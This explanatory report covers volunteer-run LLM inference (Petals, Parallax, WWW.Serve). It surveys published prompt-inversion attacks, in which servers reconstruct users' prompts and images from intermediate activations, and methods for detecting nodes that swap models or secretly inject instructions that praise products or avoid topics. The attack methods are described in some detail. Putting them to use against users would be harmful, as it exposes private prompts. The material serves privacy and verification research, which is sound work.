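Petals came out of BigScience, the research collaboration that published the open-weights model BLOOM in 2022. BLOOM's 176 billion weights take up 352 GB of memory at 16 bits each, more than four times what an 80 GB data-centre chip can hold. *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, 2023) explains how Petals can finish an answer after a volunteer switches off a computer halfway through, and measures how much this design slows the model down.

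### Sending activations instead of weights

A person with one graphics card can run a model that doesn't fit on it by offloading. The weights stay in the computer's ordinary memory, and software copies each layer to the card when its turn comes. Every new token needs every layer, so for BLOOM at 8 bits per weight, over a fast link inside the computer, the copying takes at least

176 GB × 8 ÷ 256 Gbit/s = 5.5 seconds

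per token, even if the calculations take no time at all. Petals leaves the weights in place and sends the activations instead. BLOOM's activation for one token is a list of 14,336 numbers, or 28 KiB at two bytes each, and Petals compresses it to about half that size.

The client keeps the embeddings, which make up less than 3% of BLOOM's weights, and volunteers' servers hold the 70 layers. A server needs a graphics card with at least 8 GB of memory. It always holds consecutive layers, because every extra hop between computers adds a delay. To choose a route, the client looks up the servers' speeds in the distributed hash table and measures its network delay to them. It then adds up the computing time and delay along each possible route and picks the fastest. It keeps searching in the background so it can change routes quickly when a server leaves.

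### Filling the gaps that volunteers leave

The swarm can process requests only as fast as its worst-served layer. A new server therefore loads the consecutive layers with the least capacity. Existing servers regularly check whether they would be more useful serving other layers, but they switch only if the swarm's total throughput would rise by at least 20%. With a lower threshold they would switch too often, and each switch erases the attention caches of everyone using the server's old layers.

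Borzunov and colleagues tested these rules in a simulation with 206 virtual servers that switched on and off in a daily cycle. Between 100 and 110 were active at the peak, but only 15 to 25 at the lowest point. Each server could hold 5.5 layers on average, so at the lowest point the active servers had room for roughly 80 to 140 layers in total, and the model had 70. When servers chose their layers at random, the swarm usually had no complete chain. When only new servers chose carefully, throughput fell quickly as others left. With the full rules, a complete chain was always available, and throughput mostly stayed within 10% to 15% of the best possible.

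### Replacing a server in the middle of an answer

When a server disappears, its attention cache is lost. The client could restart the answer, but a long answer might then never finish. It could also work without caches and send the entire text through the chain for every new token, but each step would then be slower than the last.

Petals avoids both by adding a second cache to the attention caches on the servers. The client keeps this one, and it contains all the inputs that each server has received so far. If a server fails, recovery works as follows:

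1. The client removes the failed server from its list and works out which layers are missing.
2. It finds the fastest available replacement, which may be two or more servers if no single one holds all the missing layers.
3. It sends the replacement all the stored inputs for those layers in one batch.
4. The replacement runs its layers on these inputs, which rebuilds the lost attention cache.
5. The client resends the input that had failed, and the answer continues from the same token.

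If the replacement also fails, the client repeats the process with another server. The other servers in the chain keep their caches, so they don't have to recompute anything.

If ten servers produce 1,000 tokens without failures, they receive 10,000 token activations in total. Each failure adds at most another 1,000. Without caches, they would receive about 5 million, because the client would send one token through all ten servers at the first step, two at the second, and so on up to 1,000. Replaying a 2,048-token BLOOM conversation requires sending about 29 MB after compression, which takes just over nine seconds at 25 megabits a second, the connection speed that Petals recommends for clients.

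In early versions, every activation went back to the client before going on to the next server. Since version 2.0, each server has sent its output to the next server and the client at the same time, according to release notes collected by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. The client needs its copy for recovery. The client and the next server can compare checksums to confirm they received the same numbers, but not that those numbers are right.

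### How well recovery works

Borzunov and colleagues compared the three approaches on a smaller BLOOM model with 7.1 billion weights, split into four stages. They ran each stage on its own graphics card and made transfers between stages fail at random. These are the average speeds for sequences of 1,024 tokens, in tokens per second:

| Chance that a transfer fails | Restart from the beginning | No caches | Petals |
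|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5 | 0.89 | 10.7 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 11.8 | 0.89 | 10.7 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.48 | 0.89 | 7.76 |
| 1 in 100 | did not finish within an hour | 0.89 | 2.17 |

Restarting is faster when nothing fails, which Borzunov and colleagues put down to their less mature software. It collapses as failures become more common because a single failure wastes all the work so far. With four stages, 1,024 tokens require 4,096 transfers. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance that all of them succeed is

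0.999⁴⁰⁹⁶ ≈ 1.7%

If *p* is the failure rate and *N* the number of transfers that must succeed in a row, the average number of transfers needed, including the wasted ones, is

((1 − *p*)⁻ᴺ − 1) ÷ *p*

For 4,096 transfers, the formula gives a total of about 59,000, or 14 times the minimum, which would reduce the speed from 15.5 to about 1.1 tokens per second. The measured speed was less than half that. It fits the formula almost exactly if returning each result to the client counts as a fifth transfer, because the answer then needs 5,120 successes in a row and restarts multiply the work by about 33. At a failure rate of 1 in 100, finishing an answer by restarting would take longer on average than the age of the universe.

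The experiment tested the recovery method under harsh conditions. At one token a second, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 means that each server drops out about every 17 minutes. A rate of 1 in 10,000, or one failure in nearly three hours, seems more realistic for a home computer. At that rate, restarting was still slightly faster than Petals in the four-stage test. But a longer chain has more servers that can fail, and by the formula, restarting with ten stages takes an average of 1.7 times the minimum work for a 1,024-token answer.

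Short answers benefit less. For 128-token answers, working without caches was as fast as Petals at a failure rate of 1 in 100, because there was little text to reprocess.

All four graphics cards were in one machine, so this test doesn't show how well Petals detects failures over the internet. In other runs, Borzunov and colleagues shut down random servers and found that Petals still produced the correct output.

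### What distance costs

Borzunov and colleagues ran BLOOM-176B on 14 servers in private homes and university labs in Europe and North America, and it produced 0.83 tokens per second. The same model produced 2.46 tokens per second on one machine with three A100s, which are powerful data-centre chips. A 300-token answer would take about six minutes on the 14 servers and two minutes on the A100s.

Distance explains only part of this gap, since most of the volunteers' cards were also slower than A100s. Tests on the same hardware with simulated network delays separate the two effects. All of these are results from 2023, for sequences of 128 tokens:

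| Set-up for BLOOM-176B | Round-trip delay | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Three A100s in one machine, without Petals | none | 2.46 |
| Three A100s as separate Petals servers | under 5 ms | 1.66 |
| Three A100s as separate Petals servers | 100 ms | 1.23 |
| The A100s divided into 12 virtual servers | under 5 ms | 1.24 |
| The A100s divided into 12 virtual servers | 100 ms | 0.57 |
| 14 real servers on two continents | varied | 0.83 |
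| Offloading on one card, best case | none | 0.18 |

The longer delay added 0.21 seconds per token with three servers and 0.95 seconds with 12, or 0.07 to 0.08 seconds per server. Faster chips can't remove this delay. Even if the computing took no time, a chain of 12 servers this far apart, working on one token at a time, could produce hardly more than one token per second.

Bandwidth mattered much less. Cutting the three A100 servers' connection from 1 gigabit to 100 megabits per second lowered their speed only from 1.71 to 1.66 tokens per second, because each activation is small.

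Splitting the model across fewer servers helps more. Version 2.0 of Petals stored the weights of Llama models in 4 bits by default, so a model needed about 40% fewer servers than at 8 bits. According to the release notes, the public swarm then ran Llama 2, a model with 70 billion weights, at up to 5 or 6 tokens per second. That is a comfortable reading speed, but generating thousands of tokens of code would be slow.

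A swarm loses less speed on work it can process in bulk. When Borzunov and colleagues sent 64 texts through BLOOM at once, without generating any new text, the 14 volunteers' servers processed 179 tokens per second, compared with 280 on the three local A100s. But offloading could in theory reach 170 on a single card here, so there is much less reason to use a swarm for this kind of work.

### Rare layers

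Recovery works only if another computer holds the missing layers. In the earlier example, a ten-stage swarm of home computers with three copies of every stage was available 99% of the time. If one stage is left with a single copy, availability falls to 89%, although the swarm has lost only two of its 30 computers.

A sample chart in the documentation for Petals' health monitor, a website that tracks the swarm, labels a swarm of eight servers "healthy" even though only one of them holds about the last third of the layers. If that server left, nobody could get an answer, even with every earlier input stored on the client. The other seven servers together hold more than 90 layers, counting duplicates, so rebalancing could cover the missing layers. But loading them would take a few minutes, and servers that switched layers would lose some of the surviving caches.

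The public swarm sometimes lost layers. In *MissingBlocksError*, the user yxdliu reported that a chat version of BLOOM often failed because no server with its first layer was online, although the health monitor showed no problem. The user typically needed about ten attempts to get the model to run. A BigScience member guessed that several servers had left at once, which could explain a short interruption, but the user replied that the problem had lasted a week. A fault in the rebalancing seems more likely, and the BigScience member also remembered such problems.

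### Entry points, weights and software

A computer joining the swarm needs the address of at least one participant. Petals comes with a fixed list of addresses to try first for the public swarm. If all the computers on that list were offline, existing members could still reach each other, but new ones would need an address from somewhere else. Before a server announces that it is online, it also checks with the health monitor whether outside computers can reach it, and a wrong reply could keep a working server out. Servers behind a firewall may need another computer to relay their traffic, as four of the 14 in the real-world test did.

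Since version 2.0, servers have downloaded their layers from Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts most open-weights models. An outage there wouldn't affect servers that had already loaded their layers, but it could stop new volunteers from joining and others from switching to layers they hadn't already downloaded. The swarm would then lose much of its ability to repair itself, which also happened to OpenAI in December 2024. A tampered file on Hugging Face would reach every server that downloaded it. A group that sets up its own private swarm can avoid the public entry points and the public monitor, and keep its own copy of the weights.

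All participants also depend on the same program. Version 2.1.0 broke one way of customising a model, and users had to wait for version 2.2.0 to get it back. Volunteers install updates at different times, which slows the spread of a faulty release, but an unnoticed bug can be on every server.

### The public swarm in 2026

Petals no longer seems to have active developers. According to Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama* in late October 2026, the code last changed on 7 September 2024, and the latest release was about three years old. Two people had made 427 of the project's 513 code contributions. The Python package had 292 downloads in a month.

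It is unclear whether the public swarm still processes requests. In April 2025, the company Kalavai's online guide, *Public Petals Swarm*, still invited people to connect their graphics cards in return for access to the models and "eternal kudos from the community".

Petals offered volunteers no strong reward, and people could use the swarm without contributing a computer. Borzunov and colleagues warned from the start that demand might exceed the supply of volunteers' computers. In one test, when eight people used 12 servers at once, each got service about 20% slower than one person alone. The researchers suggested giving volunteers points to spend on faster service.

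No company can shut Petals down for everyone, and anyone can copy the code and start a new swarm. But without maintainers, nobody is responsible for fixing security flaws or adding new models. The last release supports models built like BLOOM, Llama or Falcon. A central service can also close, but its operator would usually announce the date in advance, and customers would have someone to complain to.

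Other people are still working on the idea. SwarmLLM, a small project under development in 2026, automatically connects each new computer to its public swarm. *An Architecture for Open, Decentralized, and Scalable Large Language Model Inference* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general design for a service run by independent participants who do not trust one another.

### Parallax plans the whole network

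Petals' servers each choose their own layers, using simple rules. Tong and colleagues argue that this leaves fast cards waiting for slow ones, and their system, Parallax, plans the placement for all computers together. It considers different numbers of complete copies of the model and gives each option a score:

*k*ᵅ ÷ (*T* + (*s* ÷ *k*) × *d*)

Here *k* is the number of copies, *T* is the computing time, *s* is the number of stages across all copies, and *d* is the average delay between stages. *α* sets how much extra copies count compared with speed. Within each copy, Parallax then gives faster cards more layers, as far as their memory allows.

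Suppose the computing takes 0.4 seconds and each stage adds 0.1 seconds. The volunteers' computers can form either two copies of the model with three stages each or three copies with five stages each. Three copies score higher when *α* = 1 (3.3 against 2.9), but two score higher when *α* = 0.5 (2.0 against 1.9). The formula doesn't count the third copy's value as a spare, so an operator who lowers *α* to favor speed may end up with a less reliable network.

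When a computer leaves, its entries in the distributed hash table expire and new requests avoid it. Parallax makes a new plan for the whole network only if some layers have no host or the load has become very uneven. Planning for 256 cards takes less than 9 milliseconds, so the slow part is loading the weights. Petals can rebuild a lost attention cache, but Tong and colleagues don't describe a way for Parallax to do this, so a request may have to start again if its server leaves halfway through.

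In the paper's tests, Parallax handled on average 1.58 times as many requests as HexGen, an earlier system for mixed hardware, and up to 3.6 times as many. The paper does not compare Parallax with Petals. The abstract mentions "real volunteer nodes", but the test network consisted of seven machines in data centres, with an average delay of 10 milliseconds between them. The results are therefore good evidence for the planning method, but little evidence about how it would perform on home computers that disconnect without warning.

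### WWW.Serve avoids the chain

In WWW.Serve, every provider runs a whole model, so an answer depends on one computer at a time instead of ten or more. There are no rare layers, and tokens don't cross the internet between layers. But a model must fit on one provider's hardware, so WWW.Serve lacks the main benefit of Petals. Most of the models in its tests had 8 billion weights or fewer, and the largest, with 32 billion, ran on four A100s.

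Providers find each other by gossip, meaning that each one regularly compares its list of active providers with those of a few others, so news of arrivals and departures spreads. In a test with eight providers, requests took 241 seconds on average when each provider worked alone, 170 with a central scheduler and 175 with WWW.Serve, so doing without the central scheduler made requests only slightly slower. In another test, two of four providers left. The other two kept working, but they had too little capacity, so waiting times rose sharply.

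Wang and colleagues used one shared ledger for the providers' credits in these tests instead of the separate copies their design specifies. The tests therefore don't show how well the network would run without a shared ledger.

The credits may also concentrate the work. A provider's chance of receiving a request equals its share of all staked credits, *p*. In Wang and colleagues' model, this share changes at the rate

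(*ηλ* ÷ *S*) × *p* × (*Δ* − *Δ̄*)

where *λ* is the rate of requests, *S* the total stake, *η* a constant for how quickly providers adjust their stakes, *Δ* the provider's expected profit per request and *Δ̄* the network's average. A provider that earns more than average gets a growing share of the requests. Wang and colleagues want this effect because it drives out providers that give poor answers. But profit also depends on running costs, so a provider with cheap electricity can gain ground without giving better answers. If a few providers end up with most of the credits, an outage at one of them would affect a large part of the network, even though it has no central gateway.

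## Recovering a prompt from the data passed between computers

In a volunteer network such as Petals, other people's computers receive activations instead of the words of a prompt. In experiments since 2025, researchers playing the attacker have usually recovered most of the text from activations, and sometimes nearly all of it. Cunningham (2026), in *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*, calls activations "abstract geometric objects" and considers it infeasible to reconstruct the text from them without the model's embedding table, but anyone can download that table if the model has open weights.

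### A participant who computes correctly and keeps a copy

*Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* (Qu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker that security researchers call "honest but curious". It runs its layers correctly and passes on the right result, but also records the activations it receives. The user gets a normal answer, so has no reason to suspect anything. The attacker can analyse the recording later, for as long as necessary.

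Qu and colleagues assume that the attacker knows all the model's weights. This is realistic because splitting a secret model among participants would reveal its weights to them. Networks of this kind therefore mostly run open models, as *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) points out.

The experiments in *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (Luo, Yu and Xiao, 2025) assume that the user's own computer runs the first share of the layers. Petals protects the user less, because its client sends the embeddings straight to the first server. Each token has its own embedding in a public table, so the first server's owner can use the table to look up the words. Luo, Yu and Xiao call this case trivial and did not test it. They tested servers further along the chain, which receive numbers that several layers have already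 transformed.

### Searching for the matching text

An attacker who knows the weights can guess a prompt, run it through the earlier layers and compare the result with the recording. Guessing whole prompts would be infeasible, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵⁰ prompts of 100 tokens.

But these models process text from left to right, so the activation at each position depends only on the token there and the ones before it. The attacker can try all 32,000 possibilities for the first token, keep the one whose activation matches, and move on to the second. A prompt of 100 tokens takes at most 3.2 million tries.

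The search would fail if different prompts often produced the same activations. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that this almost never happens in standard models, and they found no such case in billions of tests on six models. The proof does not cover rounding, which can make two different activations equal.

Running most of a large model millions of times is still too slow, so Qu and colleagues narrow the search in two stages. They first look for a list of embeddings, *v*, that makes this sum as small as possible:

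‖*F*(*v*) − *A*‖² + *λ* × Σᵢ minₜ ‖*v*ᵢ − *E*(*t*)‖²

Here *A* is the recorded activations, *F* the layers before the attacker's, *E*(*t*) the embedding of token *t*, and *λ* the weight of the second term. The first term measures how far the guess's activations are from the recorded ones. The second measures how far each guessed embedding is from that of a real token, which matters because many meaningless inputs produce nearly the right activations.

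In the second stage, the attacker makes a shortlist of up to 20 tokens for each position, made up of the ten closest to the guessed embedding and the ten that a small language model ranks as most likely to come next. The attacker runs each one through the layers and keeps the best match. In the tests, the shortlist included the correct token 89.5% of the time, and when it did, the method picked that token 99.2% of the time. Nearly all the mistakes therefore happened because the correct token wasn't on the shortlist. Doubling the shortlist's length barely helped, although trying the whole vocabulary should in theory recover every token.

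### How much of the text comes back

In the main test, four participants split the 80 layers of Llama-65B, and the prompts were airline reviews from the Skytrax collection. The last participant had to work back through 60 layers and recovered 88.4% of the tokens, compared with 22.8% for the best earlier method. In one example, the attack garbled the opening sentence, including the flight number, and got the first word of the next sentence wrong, but reproduced the rest of the review word for word.

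Even when an attack recovers most of a prompt's tokens, it can miss the words that matter most. This attack fully recovered only 66% of the names and other key terms in the airline reviews. The share was higher in medical texts, at 97%, and in cases from the European Court of Human Rights, at 96%, which are closer to what a lawyer might paste in.

Customising the model did little to protect the prompt. Users often fine-tune an open model by training a small set of extra weights. Qu and colleagues hid these weights from the attacker, except for those in the attacker's own layers. The attacker alternated between guessing the text and estimating the missing weights, and still recovered 85.4% of the prompt tokens on Guanaco-65B, a fine-tuned version of Llama.

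A simpler attack can be enough when there are few layers to reverse. In *What Does the Server See?*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) skipped the shortlist and chose the token nearest to each guessed embedding. With the first five layers running on the user's device, they recovered over 99% of the tokens from Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 30 billion weights, and at least 92% from the other models they tested. Qu and colleagues had recovered only 38% with a similarly simple method, probably because they had to reverse 60 layers. Fan and colleagues' attack took about seven minutes per prompt on one consumer graphics card for a model with 8 billion weights. The prompts were short, averaging 36 tokens in one collection and 112 in the other, so a 3,000-token contract would take longer.

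The answer is exposed too, because each new token passes through the same chain of servers. When a server drops out, its replacement receives the inputs the client has stored, so another stranger has enough data to reconstruct the conversation.

### Attacks without the weights

Luo, Yu and Xiao showed that an attacker can recover a prompt without knowing the other participants' weights. In Petals, the owner of a server can also use the network as a client. The attacker sends prompts through the network, records the activations that reach their own server, and trains a classifier to match each activation to its token.

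Prompt recovery works because an activation depends mostly on the token at its own position. Luo and colleagues compared "Look at the dog sitting on the floor" with the same sentence about a cat. After one layer, the activations differed greatly at the changed word and only slightly at the words after it.

The experiments tested three attackers on models with up to 3.8 billion weights. The first could send unlimited prompts and had sample text similar to the target's, and recovered over 90% of the tokens at every layer. The second had only a different kind of text, which lacked some of the tokens in the target prompts. In one test this reduced recovery from 98% to 61%. When the attacker also put the missing tokens in random sequences and sent those through the network, recovery usually rose back above 90%. Recovery was lower for prompts that contained personal details such as names and dates,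 at 81% to 86% from the final layer.

The third attacker had no sample text and could send only about as many tokens as the model's vocabulary contains. Luo and colleagues report that this attacker typically recovered over 50% of the prompt, but that figure applies mainly to the early layers. From the final layer of Phi-3.5, Microsoft's small model, the attacker recovered between 14% and 28% with the smallest number of queries.

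A volunteer network would hardly limit the attacker's queries. The first attack needed about 2.4 million tokens and the second about 73 million. In the Petals tests, 14 volunteers' servers processed text in bulk at 179 tokens per second. At that speed, the first attack would take under four hours and the second just under five days. It is less certain how well the classifier works on other models. When Fan and colleagues tried it on Qwen3-8B, it recovered only 43% of the tokens.

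### Recovering images

*Image Prompt Reconstruction Attacks on Distributed MLLM Inference Frameworks* (Luo, Chang and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to models that accept pictures, as many now do. The attacker does not know the weights here either, but can send pictures through the network and has a collection of images similar to the target.

The attacker first has to find the image among the activations. Special tokens mark where an image starts and ends, and their activations stay almost the same whatever surrounds them. The researchers used these markers to locate all the image data in three of the four model families they tested. In the fourth, Llama 4 Scout, they found 92% to 93% of it at the final layer.

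One method then rebuilds the picture patch by patch. It works well in the early layers, but later layers mix the patches and lose detail. The other method guides an image generator with the activations and works at every layer. It usually produces the right kind of scene but not the right arrangement of objects, so a server near the end of the chain might learn that the user sent a street scene but not which street.

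Models that divide a picture into more pieces leak more information about it. In one model, increasing the number of activations per image from 4 to 324 reduced the average pixel error in reconstructed celebrity photos by almost half. The reconstructions were only 64 by 64 pixels, too small to make a scanned contract readable, and both reconstruction methods did worse on unfamiliar kinds of image.

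### Noise and compression as defences

A participant can add random noise to the activations before sending them on, but the remaining layers then have to work from the same noisy numbers as the attacker. In Qu and colleagues' test, strong noise lowered recovery only from 88.4% to 79.5%. It did more damage to the model's own text, raising its perplexity from 4.8 to 14.2. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is according to another model, and lower is better.

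Luo, Yu and Xiao tried a stronger form of noise with a mathematical privacy guarantee. It cut recovery to between 5% and 7%, but GPT-2's output became nonsense, with the word "The" repeated over and over. In one of Fan and colleagues' examples, noise strong enough to stop the attack also made the model answer a question about horror films with a passage about investments.

Rounding the activations has the same drawback. With 8 bits per number, Qu and colleagues still recovered 79% of the tokens. With 4 bits they recovered 29%, but perplexity rose to 28.3. Petals already compresses activations to about half their size, and these results suggest that this does little to protect the prompt.

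Noorbakhsh, Khalili and Sehatbakhsh (2026), in *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks*, give a mathematical reason for the conflict. If *x* is the prompt, *A* the activations and *y* the next token, then

*I*(*A*; *y*) ≤ *I*(*A*; *x*)

where *I* measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Activations can't reveal more about the next token than they do about the prompt, so activations that revealed nothing about the prompt would be useless to the model.

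A defence can still try to hide the sensitive words and keep the rest. Noorbakhsh and colleagues first show that such a defence can seem to work when it doesn't. They trained small additions to the activations to confuse an attacker, and the attacker's recovery rate fell to about 50%. But a new attacker trained on the altered activations recovered over 85%, because the additions had disguised the information without removing any of it.

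The paper's defence passes the activations through a bottleneck after each of the four layers on the user's device. In Llama-2-7B, the bottleneck reduces 4,096 numbers per token to between 256 and 1,024, which destroys some information. Rare words, such as the names of diseases, take more information to tell apart than words like "the", so they tend to disappear first. The defence reduced the recovery of sensitive words by 15% to 35% and added less than 9% to the delay. But if an attacker could recover 90% of those words without the defence, they could still recover more than half after the largest reduction.

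Fan and colleagues calculate noise that disrupts reconstruction of the prompt as much as possible while changing the model's output as little as possible. In one example, the recovered prompt was a jumble but the answer still made sense. This method is more promising than random noise, though Noorbakhsh and colleagues' experience suggests it should be tested against attackers trained to overcome it.

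### Keeping more layers at home

Split inference divides a model between the user's device and a single outside server. Cunningham ran the first two and last two of Mistral 7B's 32 layers on a home graphics card and the other 28 in a rented data centre. A simple classifier recovered 59% of the tokens from the activations sent to the data centre, and 35% when the first eight layers ran at home. The system generated 8 to 9 tokens per second over a connection with an 80-millisecond round trip. Each extra layer at home added about 3 milliseconds to the roughly 120 that a token took.

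These leakage figures apply only if the server does not have the weights of the layers that run at home. Mistral 7B is public, so users would have to retrain those layers and keep the new weights secret. Cunningham also calls the figures a lower bound, because the classifier learned from only about 880 examples and its results varied by about 10 percentage points between runs. However, the test gave the attacker matching pairs of text and activations, which a server's owner would not normally have if the first layers were private.

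| Test | What the attacker has | Layers before the attacker | Tokens recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues, Qwen3-30B | All weights | 5 | over 99% |
| Qu and colleagues, Llama-65B | All weights | 60 | 88.4% |
| Qu and colleagues, Guanaco-65B | All weights except most of the fine-tuned additions | 60 | 85.4% |
| Luo and colleagues, Phi-3.5, prompts with personal details | Unlimited queries | 32 | 81% |
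| Cunningham, Mistral 7B | About 880 matched examples | 8 | 35% |

The tests used different models and texts, but they suggest that the attacker's knowledge matters more than the number of layers. In Qu and colleagues' tests with five participants, the second participant recovered 93% of the tokens after 16 layers, and the last recovered 87% after 64. Running a few more layers on the user's own computer therefore does little to stop an attacker who has the weights. The Guanaco result shows that light retraining may not be enough either.

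A more basic objection is that Mistral 7B did not need to be split. In Cunningham's measurements, the same home graphics card could run the whole model at about 39 tokens per second, more than four times as fast as the split version, without sending anything to a server. Splitting makes sense only for a model too large for the user's own hardware. Cunningham estimates that a split model with 70 billion weights would run at about 8 to 9 tokens per second.

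### Computing on encrypted data

Ordinary encryption protects activations as they travel between computers, but each server has to decrypt them before it can run its layers. Homomorphic encryption removes that step by letting a server calculate with encrypted numbers and return an encrypted result. In secure multi-party computation, several computers compute a result together without any of them seeing the full data. Either method would stop the attacks described here.

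The obstacle is speed. These methods handle addition and multiplication, but a language model also needs other functions, which the software must approximate or break into many smaller steps. Luo, Yu and Xiao cite a 2023 system that took 14 minutes to produce one token with Llama-7B. At that rate, a 300-token summary would take almost three days. They describe this as about 840 times slower than normal, which assumes a normal speed of one token per second. It is about 33,000 times slower than the 39 tokens per second that Cunningham's home card reached with a model of similar size.

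Cunningham's own estimates are lower: homomorphic encryption is 100 to 1,000 times slower than an ordinary cloud service, multi-party computation is 8 to 50 times slower, and hardware that shields a computation from the machine's owner is 2 to 3 times slower. Even at 50 times slower, a summary that normally takes 10 seconds would take more than eight minutes. That delay might be acceptable for a few very sensitive documents, but not for a conversation.

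### One known company or many strangers

A central operator doesn't need any of these attacks, because it receives the prompt as readable text. It can also keep a record of everything a customer asks. But the customer knows which company runs the service and what it has promised, and can sue if it breaks those promises, as ChatGPT users have tried to do.

The owner of one computer in a swarm sees only the requests that pass through it. The user usually doesn't know who that owner is, and probably has no contract with them. Qu and colleagues ran their attacks only in simulation. It would be hard to find out whether anyone has done the same on a real network, because the user can't tell whether an owner has kept a copy of the activations.

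The risk grows with the length of the chain. If a share *m* of owners is curious and a request passes through *n* servers chosen at random, the chance that at least one curious owner receives it is

1 − (1 − *m*)ⁿ

If one owner in 100 is curious, a request that passes through a chain of ten servers has about a 9.6% chance of reaching a curious owner. After 100 requests through different chains, it is almost certain that at least one has. In a marketplace where one computer runs the whole model, the chance is 1% for one request and 63% for 100. These figures assume that servers are chosen at random, but Petals looks for the fastest route, so a curious owner with a fast server could receive far more than an average share of the requests.

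A user with one harmless question may prefer distributed serving to a company that keeps a complete history. But a central service is safer for a lawyer sending a client's contract, because a single leak can do the damage and the lawyer needs to know who is responsible.

Qu and colleagues reported their findings to the developers of Petals and of LocalAI, another open-source project that can split a model across computers. They advised people to share a model only with participants they trust. For example, a few law firms could set up a private swarm under a written agreement. Each firm could still read the others' prompts, but would know whose computers had handled its documents and whom to sue if something leaked.

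## Checking that an unknown computer ran the right model

The owner of a node in a marketplace earns a fee for each job and can earn more by doing less work, which may make the result wrong. Running a model with 8 billion weights instead of one with 70 billion takes about a ninth of the computation, and storing weights in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the memory they need by three-quarters. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) lists other ways to save, such as skipping layers, ignoring the early part of a long conversation, or returning a stored answer to a similar question. Some owners may instead want to influence the answers. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) warn in *TOPLOC* that a provider could retrain a model to favour certain views or add instructions that the customer never sees.

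The customer often can't tell from the text which model wrote it. A smaller model's summary of a contract may read well but leave out an important clause. Verifiable inference is a family of methods for checking whether a computer ran the requested model.

### Why honest computers disagree

The obvious check is to run the same prompt on a trusted computer and compare the answers. This fails because computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions matters. With three significant digits, for example,

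(1,000 + 4) + 4 = 1,000, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) = 1,010

A chip adds up thousands of numbers at each layer, and the order of the additions depends on the type of chip, the software and the other requests in the batch. Because of rounding, a different order can give a slightly different total. As in Claude's compiler fault, these tiny differences can change which of two almost equally probable tokens is picked, after which the rest of the answer differs. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment that sent one prompt to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times and got 80 different answers, even though the software always picked the most probable token. Engineers can remove this variation by fixing the order of the additions, but only if everyone uses the same chips and software, which independent owners rarely do.

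A checker therefore has to tolerate small differences but still detect large ones. Checking an answer is often three to five times faster per token than generating it, because a node has to generate one token at a time, while a checker already has the whole text and can process it in a single pass.

### TOPLOC compares the largest activations

Ong and colleagues' method, TOPLOC, works as follows:

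1. While answering, the node looks at the final layer's activation for one token in every 32. In Llama 3.1 8B this is a list of 4,096 numbers. The node finds the 128 largest and notes their positions and values.
2. It computes a polynomial that passes through these 128 points. Two coefficients are enough to describe a line through two points, and 128 coefficients are enough for this polynomial. At 2 bytes each they take up 256 bytes. Another 2 bytes hold a number that the node uses to shorten the positions, for a total of 258 bytes per 32 tokens.
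3. The node sends this record along with its answer.
4. A checker with the same weights runs the prompt and answer through the model in one pass and finds the 128 largest activations again.
5. The checker uses the polynomial to look up the node's value at each of these positions, and accepts the answer if the two sets of values are close enough.

Storing all the activations for 32 tokens would take 262 KB, about 1,000 times as much. The largest activations are also the most reliable, because rounding most affects the small numbers left when two nearly equal ones cancel out. A computer stores each activation as a power of two multiplied by some digits. When Ong and colleagues compared repeated runs of 2,000 prompts, the power of two matched for 99.5% of the 128 largest activations, but for only 91.5% of all 4,096.

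TOPLOC rejects an answer if more than about 38 of the 128 powers of two differ, or if the remaining digits differ too much on average. The tests left a wide gap between honest and dishonest runs:

| What the node did | Powers of two that differed, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Ran the right model on different graphics cards | at most 20 |
| Ran the right model with different attention software | at most 28 |
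| Added a short instruction to praise tacos | at least 67 |
| Added an instruction to avoid discussing poverty | at least 74 |
| Added an instruction to advertise a vitamin supplement | at least 95 |
| Ran a different model | at least 125 |

TOPLOC also detected nodes that claimed to use 32-bit arithmetic but used 16-bit. It never flagged an honest node or missed a dishonest one in these tests. However, Ong and colleagues chose the limits after examining the errors in some of the same tests, so the method might do slightly worse on new data.

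A more serious weakness is that TOPLOC shows only that the right model processed the text, not that it wrote the text. A node can write the answer with a small model, then run the large model over it once to get genuine activations. This still saves the node money, because one pass costs much less than writing the whole answer with the large model.

Small changes are hard to detect too. Ong and colleagues found that only a narrow margin separates 8-bit from 16-bit arithmetic, and they expect slight retraining or minor prompt changes to be hard to catch. A malicious customer might also search for prompts that cause unusually large rounding errors, so that an honest node fails the check.

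### Token-DiFR fixes the random choices

Token-DiFR, the main method in Karvonen and colleagues' paper, checks how the node chose each token, which TOPLOC can't do. Most serving programs calculate a score for every possible token, add some random noise, and pick the token with the highest total:

total = score + *T* × noise

where *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how varied the answers are. The noise comes from a generator that always produces the same sequence from the same starting number, or seed. If the customer and the node agree on a seed, an honest node has almost no freedom in what it writes.

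Suppose *T* is 1 and the model gives "contract" a score of 5.0 and "agreement" 4.6. The seed produces noise of 0.2 and 0.9, so the totals are 5.2 and 5.5, and an honest node writes "agreement". The checker's computer rounds differently and gets 5.19 and 5.51, but "agreement" still has the higher total. If the node had written "contract", the gap would be 0.32. The checker caps very large gaps, averages the gaps over many tokens, and compares the result with the average from honest runs.

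More than 98% of tokens matched exactly between honest runs. Karvonen and colleagues measured detection by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen dishonest batch of tokens looks worse than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. These are the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of their three models to check:

| Tokens checked | Weights compressed to 4 bits | Attention cache compressed to 8 bits | Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
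|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.978 | 0.832 | 0.528 |
| 300 | 0.9993 | 0.922 | 0.556 |
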